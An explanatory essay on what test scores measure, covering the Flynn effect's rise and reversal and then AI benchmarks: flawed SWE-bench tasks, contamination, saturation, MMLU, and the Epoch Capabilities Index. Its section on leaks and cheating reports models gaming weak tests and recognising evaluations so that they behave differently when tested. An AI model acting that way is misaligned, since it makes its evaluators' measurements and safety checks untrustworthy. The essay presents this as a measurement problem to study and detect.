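Gains on crystallised tests slowed to just 0.4 points a decade after 1987, and gains on fluid tests halved after 1985. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declining scores in seven European countries. Scores kept rising elsewhere. King's College London's *Intelligence test meta analysis supports Flynn effect* describes an analysis of Raven's scores from 1950 to 2014 that found faster gains in low-income countries.

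Norway has some of the best evidence of a reversal because the army tested most young men. Their average IQ rose from 99.5 for those born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Some researchers suspected that less able parents were having more children, lowering each generation's genetic potential. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) tested this idea by comparing brothers. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, and the younger ones don't systematically get worse genes. If the genetic explanation were right, scores would fall across the population from one birth year to the next, but not from older to younger brothers.

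Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, compared brothers' scores using two methods. With the first, which allowed for birth order, they found that scores within families rose until around 1975 and then fell, though by substantially less than scores across families. The second method used families whose first two children were boys and made further adjustments, including one for missing scores. More men lacked scores in the later years, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. After the adjustments, the trends within and across families matched. The finding that something in the environment lowered scores is secure because both methods support it. The stronger claim that genetic change played a negligible part relies more on the adjustments.

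Fertility data also count against the genetic explanation. In Norway, men with low scores did not have more children than others. In Sweden, higher-scoring men born between 1951 and 1967 had more children, according to research cited in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*.

The pattern within families may not be the same everywhere. In *It Runs in the Family*, Wänström, O'Keefe and colleagues (2023) compared families by the first child's birth year and found larger gains than earlier studies had found for individual children. They used school-type tests of reading and mathematics, which may partly explain the contrast with Norway.

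Evidence for the United States is weaker. Dworak and colleagues analysed the answers of 394,378 American adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. They counted a trend only if it reached 0.02 standard deviations (0.3 IQ points) a year. By that standard, overall scores fell, as did scores on matrix reasoning and on letter and number series. Verbal reasoning showed no clear trend, and scores for mentally rotating three-dimensional objects rose. The participants were volunteers on a free personality-testing website, so the 2018 visitors may have differed from the 2006 visitors. In Northwestern University's *Americans IQ scores are lower in some areas higher in one* (2023), Dworak warns against concluding that Americans are becoming less intelligent and says they could just be "getting worse at taking tests".

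Falling scores raise the same invariance problem as rising scores. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites a recent Norwegian study suggesting that changes in the test's properties and in people's specialised skills may explain the variation in scores better than changes in intelligence. Norwegian scores fell sharply in arithmetic and vocabulary, perhaps because young men now calculate with digital tools and some of the test's words had become old-fashioned.

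Scores can also rise again after a rise has stopped. In four representative German-speaking samples, totalling 1,223 people, scores on a Raven's test stagnated between 2001 and 2011 but had risen by 2024. These data met the requirements for invariance. Different abilities can also change in opposite directions. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports that in a small, highly selected group of Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, scores for verbal fluency rose by 0.32 points a year from 1992 to 2016, while scores for verbal analogies fell by 0.30 points a year.

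### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed many causes for the long rise. The table gives the main ones, mostly following the assessment by Pietschnig and Voracek.

| Proposed cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| More and better schooling | Extra schooling raises scores; adults gained more than children | Fluid tests, which depend least on schooling, rose most; even infants' scores rose |
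| Better nutrition | Malnutrition lowers fluid scores most; people also grew taller | Children should have gained as much as adults |
| Less infectious disease | Countries with more disease have lower average scores | Children should have gained as much as adults; the effect is hard to separate from nutrition |
| Less lead in petrol and paint | May explain 4 to 5 points in the US since the 1970s | Cannot explain earlier gains, when exposure was rising |
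| Screens and other technology | Could train visual reasoning | Scores rose fast in the 1920s and in rural Kenya; video game experts did no better on Raven's |
| More guessing on multiple-choice tests | Direct studies found an effect | Scores rose before such tests were common |
| Smaller families | One calculation for Iowa attributed 1.4 points a decade to them | Since 1960, gains have been larger where fertility was higher |
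| Fewer marriages between relatives | Simulations show that it could raise scores | At most about 3 points in 50 years |

Schooling has the strongest support, but it can't explain the whole rise in scores. In 2001 Flynn and the economist William Dickens suggested how several small causes could together have had a large effect. Someone who reasons slightly better may get a more demanding job, which gives them more practice at reasoning. When many people improve, they also make one another's surroundings more demanding. If each point gained leads to another 0.6 points, an initial gain of 4 points grows to 4 / (1 − 0.6) = 10. Pietschnig and Voracek found that most of their results were consistent with this idea, but no one had yet tested it directly.

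Their preferred explanation combines better health, better schooling and smaller families. They suggest that as life became safer, people had fewer children and put more into developing particular abilities. The theory is hard to refute because it allows different causes in different countries, so it can fit almost any pattern of gains. It also includes smaller families as a cause, although their own data are evidence against that.

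### A forecast from 1980

A forecaster in 1980 who knew of Flynn's American data could have projected further gains of 3 points a decade. That forecast would have held up well in the United States for some time, since Trahan and colleagues found no sign of a slowdown in norms collected up to 2010. The forecaster would also have been right to expect that test publishers would need to keep renewing their norms.

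Other forecasts would have been less accurate. The table extends each earlier trend over the later period and compares the result with what happened. It uses the American rate for Norway, where men born in 1962 reached testing age in about 1980.

| Scores | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Overall IQ, 31 countries, 1976–2013 | 11.1 | 8.5 |
| Fluid tests, 1985–2013 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Crystallised tests, 1987–2011 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
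| Norwegian men born in 1975, compared with 1962 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Norwegian men born in 1991, compared with 1962 | 8.7 | 0.2 |

The Norwegian forecast was about one point too high after thirteen years and 8.5 points too high after twenty-nine. Over the longer period, a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

This was hard to predict from the three decades before 1980, when scores rose fairly steadily. A longer record would have shown that the pace had already changed several times. Considering the causes would also have helped, because several of them have limits. More food does not help once people are well fed, and a test-taker who already guesses at every unknown answer cannot guess more often.

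In 2007, when scores had already begun to fall in some countries, it was still hard to predict when American scores would stop rising. Elbert Russell used the norming samples of three successive Wechsler adult tests to estimate that overall IQ would level off by 2024. But the publisher had excluded more people from the newest sample, which probably inflated its scores. Allowing for that, Russell thought the plateau could have come as early as 2004.

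A forecaster could predict IQ scores correctly and still misinterpret them. If average scores rose by 12 points between 1980 and 2020, the average person in 2020 would score higher than 79% of people in 1980. Without measurement invariance, that comparison would describe only performance on the 1980 test. It would not show that the average person had become more intelligent than 79% of the earlier generation.

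## What does an AI benchmark score measure?

An AI benchmark can stop being useful within two years, whereas IQ norms take decades to go out of date. To benchmark a model, researchers define a construct, choose tasks that should reveal it, set a rule for scoring the answers, and make a claim about the model based on the result. The score can lose its validity at any of these four steps.

### From construct to published score

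OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, but abandoned it 18 months later. The company explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The construct was the ability to do software engineering without human help. That work includes deciding what to build, designing it and reviewing other people's code. The benchmark tests only the ability to change existing code to resolve a reported problem.

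The tasks come from twelve open-source Python projects. Each pairs a problem report with the change programmers made to fix it. The tasks are real work, but they reveal little about other programming languages or a company's private code, and anyone could read the solutions online. Many tasks in the original 2023 version had faults, so OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 1,699 tasks from it, with three engineers per task, and kept 500.

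A model receives the report and the code, and its change must pass a set of hidden tests. The programmers who solved the problem wrote those tests to check their own solution, so the tests are a poor check on anyone else's. In one task, the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the report doesn't mention, so a model that solves the problem with a function of another name fails. In another task, the tests check for three faults, but the report describes only one.

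OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Hard tasks are more likely to be faulty, so that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks are sound, those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no one could pass them from the report alone, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%.

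The best published score on the software engineering benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Someone who took the score as a measure of software engineering ability would have concluded that progress was slowing as models neared mastery.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents supervised by humans had judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers had judged 34.1% broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so at least about 10 points of the 80.3% came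 from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task if the tests are too lax, or if it guesses or remembers details missing from the task description.

Benchmark builders can avoid much of this. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that 25 of the 98 graded milestones in another coding benchmark had a test that depended on an unstated name or file location. Across four further benchmarks, the problem affected a third or more of the tasks whose descriptions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, but almost none of the tasks that the builders had screened or written to fit the tests.

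### A review of 445 benchmarks

Faults like these are common, according to Bean and colleagues. Their 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024.

Of the articles that introduced these benchmarks, 78% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned a contested idea, such as harmlessness. Only about 41% of all the articles had a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some 12% chose their tasks entirely from data that was easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. Only 16% used error margins or statistical tests to compare models.

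About 53% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did. That count is lenient because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want. The percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most influential.

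Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | Applied to GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the construct | Defined as informal reasoning, but the problems need both reading and logic, and testers should assess the effect of each |
| Measure nothing else | Slips in arithmetic can lower the score; the scoring could accept an unevaluated expression |
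| Choose representative tasks | The writers worked from varied prompts; reworded versions of each question would help |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Does not apply, since the questions were new |
| Prepare for leaks | Needs a reserve of unpublished questions; models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Compare models statistically | Large test, with repeated runs and standard deviations |
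| Analyse errors | Not done by the original authors |
| Justify the claim | Needs an account of how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics but less clearly valid as a measure of logical reasoning. Its validity therefore depends on the claim the score is used to support, and Messick argued the same about tests for people.

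Claims about general ability are the hardest to support. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compare benchmarks of "language understanding" to a museum in a children's story that claims to display everything in the world. Its rooms hold an arbitrary selection of objects, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues accept that such benchmarks are useful, but argue that no finite set of tasks can represent a general ability.

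### An audit of MMLU

MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) use the two-parameter IRT model to analyse the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and conclude that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts rather than reasoning. Many people read its score, a single percentage, as a measure of general capability.

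They divided the questions into 3,153 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 10,889 on everything else, assuming that STEM questions generally need more reasoning. A statistical model with a separate ability for each group was better at predicting answers left out of the fitting than a model with a single ability. But the two abilities correlated at 0.965, so they share about 93% of their variance.

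Paquin and Jain also checked whether the same features of wording made both STEM and non-STEM questions hard. A high density of names, such as those of people and places, was associated with greater difficulty in STEM questions but not in the others. Of the nine features tested, only this one had an effect that clearly differed between the two groups under the strictest test. All nine together explained less than 4% of the differences in difficulty.

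Of the 50 models with the best overall scores, 11 (22%) are not among the top 50 on STEM. The small size of the STEM set could explain some of this difference, because a shorter test gives less reliable rankings whatever it covers. When Paquin and Jain drew random sets of questions as small as the STEM set, 14% of the top 50 dropped out, and when they drew random sets of whole subjects, 22% did.

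The audit therefore shows that MMLU measures slightly more than one ability, not that it mainly measures recall. STEM is a rough stand-in for reasoning, since college biology requires a lot of memory and formal logic counts as non-STEM. The correlation of 0.965 may also overstate how closely the two abilities are related among leading models, because the models in the study range from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Such a wide range raises correlations, just as a narrow range among employees lowers them. Some models tuned for reasoning did relatively better on STEM.

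### Nomological networks

To find out whether a benchmark measures reasoning or recall, researchers need a theory of how each relates to other things they can measure. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that AI researchers should build such a theory before the benchmark. A "nomological network", Cronbach and Meehl's term, is a set of testable relations among constructs and measures, like those that supported the anxiety test they made up as an example.

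Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example. A researcher might start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a sequence and judging a logical argument. The theory would also predict that reasoning scores rise with working memory and are unrelated to emotional intelligence. The researcher builds a benchmark for each task and checks that it agrees with independent benchmarks of the same task and predicts relevant outcomes. A weighted average of the task scores gives a reasoning score. Finally, the researcher tests many AI models and checks whether the correlations match the theory's predictions. If they don't, either the benchmarks or the theory must change.

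Philosophers of measurement have proposed two main alternatives. Denny Borsboom requires that the construct exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because researchers have so far traced the internal mechanisms of mainly narrow behaviours, such as addition. Messick instead asked whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that this question gives little help in deciding what reasoning is.

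The proposal suits AI in that a model, unlike a person, can take hundreds of tests. Its weakness is that the theory describes people. If a model reasoned well but had a poor working memory, the benchmark might be faulty, or abilities might be organised differently in models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, but accepts that the theory may need revising. The MMLU audit also suggests that researchers would struggle to show that a benchmark measures one ability and not related ones, because scores on different subjects correlate at 0.965.

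*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared benchmarks that measure how often models give harmful answers. Measures of the same category of harm should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of other categories, but they did so in only four of ten categories.

### Leaks, wrong answers and cheating

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. To check for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID, and included the line numbers.

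This proves that leaks happened, but it doesn't show how many points they added. The best clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, or 6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. Memory helps most on faulty tasks like this, because it supplies what the description leaves out. Some of the 31 successes may have been good guesses.

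Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the scores of capable models. Paquin and Jain cite an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU. If the key marks the right answer wrong in every one of these cases, a model that knew everything would score about 93.5%, and a model that scored much higher would probably have learned the key's mistakes.

Developers can also tune a model to a test, even if its questions have not leaked, by training the model on similar tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds that GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical word problems, rank models differently, but that the rankings agree much better when every model first practises the type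 of task. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in practice rather than in mathematical ability.

A model cheats when it satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task. For example, it might write code that returns the expected answers only for the tested cases. Weak tests make this easier. OpenAI reports that human reviewers judged the tests too lax for 9.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, while AI agents flagged 4.1%. These figures measure how many tasks allow a false pass, not how often models cheat, since a genuine but incomplete attempt can also pass lax tests.

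A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) warns that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test". In the `edit_only` task, GPT-5.2 wrote that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". A model that recognises a coding test can score higher by directing its work towards the tests. The problem is more serious for safety benchmarks, because a model could behave well only when it detects a test. One transcript cannot show how often models change their behaviour in this way, but researchers could estimate it by giving models the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as ordinary work.

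*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that no one should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The audit trail would include checks for leaks, a list of requirements that the tests assume but the task descriptions omit, and a second score on the tasks that remain after flawed ones are removed. For SWE-Bench Pro, that second score would have shown how much of the 80.3% came from sound tasks.

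### Saturation

Even a sound benchmark stops separating the leading models once they all get nearly perfect scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives an accuracy of about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers used for years to test new methods.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that ceiling, they call it stagnated. They measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks with an index based on the best score, s₁, the fifth-best, s₅, and the number of questions, n:

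index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²), where SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

SE is the expected random error in the gap between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with this error, and close to 0 when it is large. The finding that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks are saturated is based on the 29 that had an index of 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on how the index estimates random error. The usual formula divides by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. Their formula gives an index of 0.93, which they class as very high saturation, while the usual formula gives 0.09, which they class as low. When they applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, the ranking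 by saturation changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class out of five. The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. A very hard test would look saturated if the top five models all scored 20%.

Many benchmark builders keep their questions private to protect the test. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advise builders not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Secrecy also protects mainly against leaks, so models that learn to do the tasks will reach the top of a private test as well.

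Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed several properties together, age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. The number of questions is a predictor partly because the saturation index is calculated from it. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

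Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, but scores can also level off because the benchmark is flawed. On SWE-bench Verified, scores level off partly because faulty tests reject correct work.

### Ranking models and measuring them

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that benchmarks rank models well even though their scores are poor measurements. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His argument is meant to explain why the field advanced even though researchers put test questions on the internet and competed on them for years, against statisticians' advice to lock them away.

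His main evidence comes from programs that classify pictures. Those that did better on ImageNet, the leading benchmark of the 2010s, generally did better on other picture collections too. Researchers then built a collection called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. They trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies differed between collections, even similar ones.

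Some results for language programs agree. *SHELF* (2026) ranks 24 embedding models, which turn text into numbers that represent its meaning. An artificial benchmark for identifying a text's subject put them in a similar order to two natural collections. When Ding removed the faulty tests from the coding benchmark, scores shifted but the overall ranking held. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used models' known scores to predict missing ones. The predictions correctly ordered 92% of pairs of models at least five points apart on a benchmark, and 88% of all pairs at least two points apart. The figure must therefore be below 88% for pairs between two and five points apart.

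Rankings of models with similar scores are much less dependable. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* ranked 13 models under different combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, while those in the middle changed places. The MMLU audit by Paquin and Jain included seven pairs of duplicate models, and the two models in a pair typically ranked one place apart but could be as many as 11 apart. Someone choosing a model usually wants to compare the best few, and a benchmark often cannot distinguish between them.

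Hardt doubts that the stability of the ImageNet years extends to language models. Developers now train on much of the internet, so one model may have had more training on the tested task than another. He recommends giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them, the method that brought results on GSM8K and MathQA closer together.

He also warns that rankings based on many tasks can change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weaker models that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but come between B and A on the third. A falls from second to fourth on that task, and its average rank becomes 2. B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

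Even a perfectly stable ranking would be only an ordinal scale, so a forecaster could not use it to estimate the speed of progress.

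## Can one number describe how capable a model is?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. AI researchers have tried to summarise this pattern with a single number, as psychologists did with g. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks. Epoch compares the ECI to an IQ test because the index is meant to capture a broad ability useful in many tasks.

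### The first factor studies

In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests.

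*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applies principal component analysis to scores from about 100 models. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%.

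In human test batteries, g accounts for only 40 to 50% of the variance, though the methods count variance differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. More importantly, IQ tests compare people of the same age, whereas these studies put tiny and huge models in the same sample.

### Why models might have a general factor

If psychologists gave the same tests to children aged 5 to 15, the older children would do better at everything. If the psychologists ignored age, its effect would look like a powerful general ability. In models, the effect of size may look like general ability too. Epoch AI lists ECI scores for six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, and they rise with every step in size, from 87 at half a billion parameters to 119 at 32 billion.

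Size is only part of the explanation, however. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from April 2026 scores 145, while Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from July 2024, scores 129. Better data and training methods presumably account for much of the difference. Because developers copy one another's methods, these improvements also tend to raise many scores at once.

Models are also related to one another in ways that most people in a norming sample are not. Many were trained on text from the same websites, and a sample of several hundred open-weight models usually includes many modified copies of a few originals. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* warns that related models can violate the assumption that test-takers are independent. Asking one model the same questions again reduces the noise in its score but doesn't add another test-taker. So 591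 models are weaker evidence about the structure of ability than 591 unrelated people would be.

A general factor could appear even if the underlying abilities were unrelated. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that companies may work on every domain before each release, for example by buying separate training data for mathematics, law and programming. All the scores would then rise together, even if getting better at mathematics didn't make the model better at law. Alternatively, the scores may rise together because of an underlying general capability, similar to the one IQ tests are supposed to measure.

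Performance on unfamiliar tasks can help separate the two explanations. One of Epoch's benchmarks uses puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret. Models have improved at these puzzles, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game. On one of Epoch's programming benchmarks, models also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that some skill transfers between tasks, but they don't show how far, since a model could have learned to solve the secret puzzles from other games. A direct test would be to train a model in only one domain and see whether its scores rise in the others. The same experiment would test mutualism in people, but it is much easier to run on a machine.

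### Separating size from ability

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tries to remove the effect of model size. It argues that both earlier approaches fail because neither correctly separates a model's size from its abilities.

Factor analysis doesn't include model size as a variable, so the main "ability" it finds is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. Ruan and colleagues started from scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training. They replaced size with the principal components of benchmark scores and used those to predict performance on other tasks. The first component is also a proxy for size. Unlike factor analysis, their method doesn't account for measurement error, so it treats the quirks of particular benchmarks as abilities.

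The thesis combines the two approaches in a model called the structured capabilities model. Size predicts each ability, as in a scaling law, and the abilities then predict the benchmark scores with some error, as in factor analysis. A model's estimated ability can therefore be higher or lower than expected for its size. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and covered the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks.

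The structured model fitted the scores better than factor analysis did on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method did on benchmarks that were not used in the fit. The prediction result is more persuasive, because a statistical model can fit existing data well without capturing anything real.

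Despite these results, if adding parameters makes a model better at nearly everything, a general factor that tracks size reflects a real difference between models, and someone choosing between a small model and a large one can rely on it. But treating the factor as a newly discovered mental ability would be a mistake, because it mostly reflects model size, which the developer chose. The method is also hard to apply to the most capable models, because developers seldom publish the sizes of those models.

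### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses no information about model size. Its main purpose is to compare models that differ widely in ability, because a single benchmark can compare only models of roughly similar ability. For example, GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The much later o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a set of commonsense language puzzles. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of ability, and the ECI applies this method to data that Epoch keeps up to date.

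Epoch AI first puts the scores on a common scale, as its *Included benchmarks* explains. Where guessing earns marks, Epoch rescales the scores so that pure guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, 70% becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 60%. Where a known share of a benchmark's questions are faulty, Epoch counts the highest achievable score as 100%. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the questions in the three easier tiers were faulty, so a score of 40% there becomes 40 / 57, or about 70%. If a model has been run at several settings, Epoch uses its best score on each benchmark.

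The next step is to fit this formula to all the scores:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the two-parameter IRT formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the benchmark's slope, corresponds to a question's discrimination.

As in other IRT analyses, the method estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. They then adjusted these values to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs. The method can handle the missing scores because enough models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

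A small invented example shows how this works. To keep it simple, assume that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |

Model A scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability must equal that benchmark's difficulty, which we set at 100. Model B scored 88% on the same benchmark, which puts it 20 points higher, at 120, since σ(0.1 × 20) = 0.88. Model B scored 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark 10 points above B, at 130, since σ(0.1 × −10) = 0.27. The formula can now predict Model A's score on the hard benchmark, which no one has observed. Model A is 30 points below that benchmark, so it should score σ(0.1 × −30), or about 5%.

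Suppose someone then gives Model A the hard benchmark and it scores 30%, beating Model B. No set of values could reproduce all four scores, because with positive slopes the formula always gives the more capable model a higher score on every benchmark. The computer could only find values that fit the scores approximately. The gaps between the fitted and actual scores would show that A was unusually good at the hard benchmark for its overall level, and real data contain many gaps like these.

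### An arbitrary zero and unit

As in any IRT model, the zero point is arbitrary, so Model A's level of 100 could have been any other number. The unit is arbitrary too, since doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes leaves the model's predictions the same. Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead fixes its scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

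Those two models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale. GPT-5 is 46% higher on this scale and 15% higher on the other, and neither percentage is meaningful. Differences can be compared within a single scale, but equal differences represent equal gains in ability only if the formula is right.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of why the slopes matter. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The formula then gives these expected scores:

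| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ECI 130) | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5 (ECI 150) | 59% | 72% |

The two models differ by 68 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 36 on the other benchmark, but both gaps correspond to 20 points of ECI. In a plain average of percentages, ARC-AGI would contribute almost twice as much to the gap as the other benchmark.

Epoch now fits the formula with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model as well as a best estimate. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0 or 100% provide little information. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, because almost any high value would fit the data when nearly every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates that difficulty.

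### Current scores and how well they predict

The ECI now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, which range from chess puzzles to paid freelance projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). According to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 126.

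Differences of one or two points at the top mean little. In Epoch's table, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (90% interval 159 to 166) and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (159 to 165). Scores can also change when a model hasn't, because every new result alters the joint fit. This is presumably why the same table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 161 instead of 162.

One number predicts a model's individual benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that predicted scores accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same scores were used in the fit.

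Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of much the same data, in which two components explained most of the variance. The first resembled general capability. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because Claude models often combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

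### When one number misleads

The overall ranking could have misled someone choosing a model for programming in the autumn of 2026. Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the overall ECI. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall ECI of 170. GPT-6 Astra had a higher overall score than Claude Fable 5.1 and a record 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, three points below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

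The overall score is even less informative about specialised models. DeepSeek Coder 33B, built for programming, has an ECI score of 96, while Yi-34B, a general model of almost the same size released on the same day in November 2023, has a score of 117. The gap reflects the range of subjects in the index and does not show that DeepSeek Coder was worse at programming.

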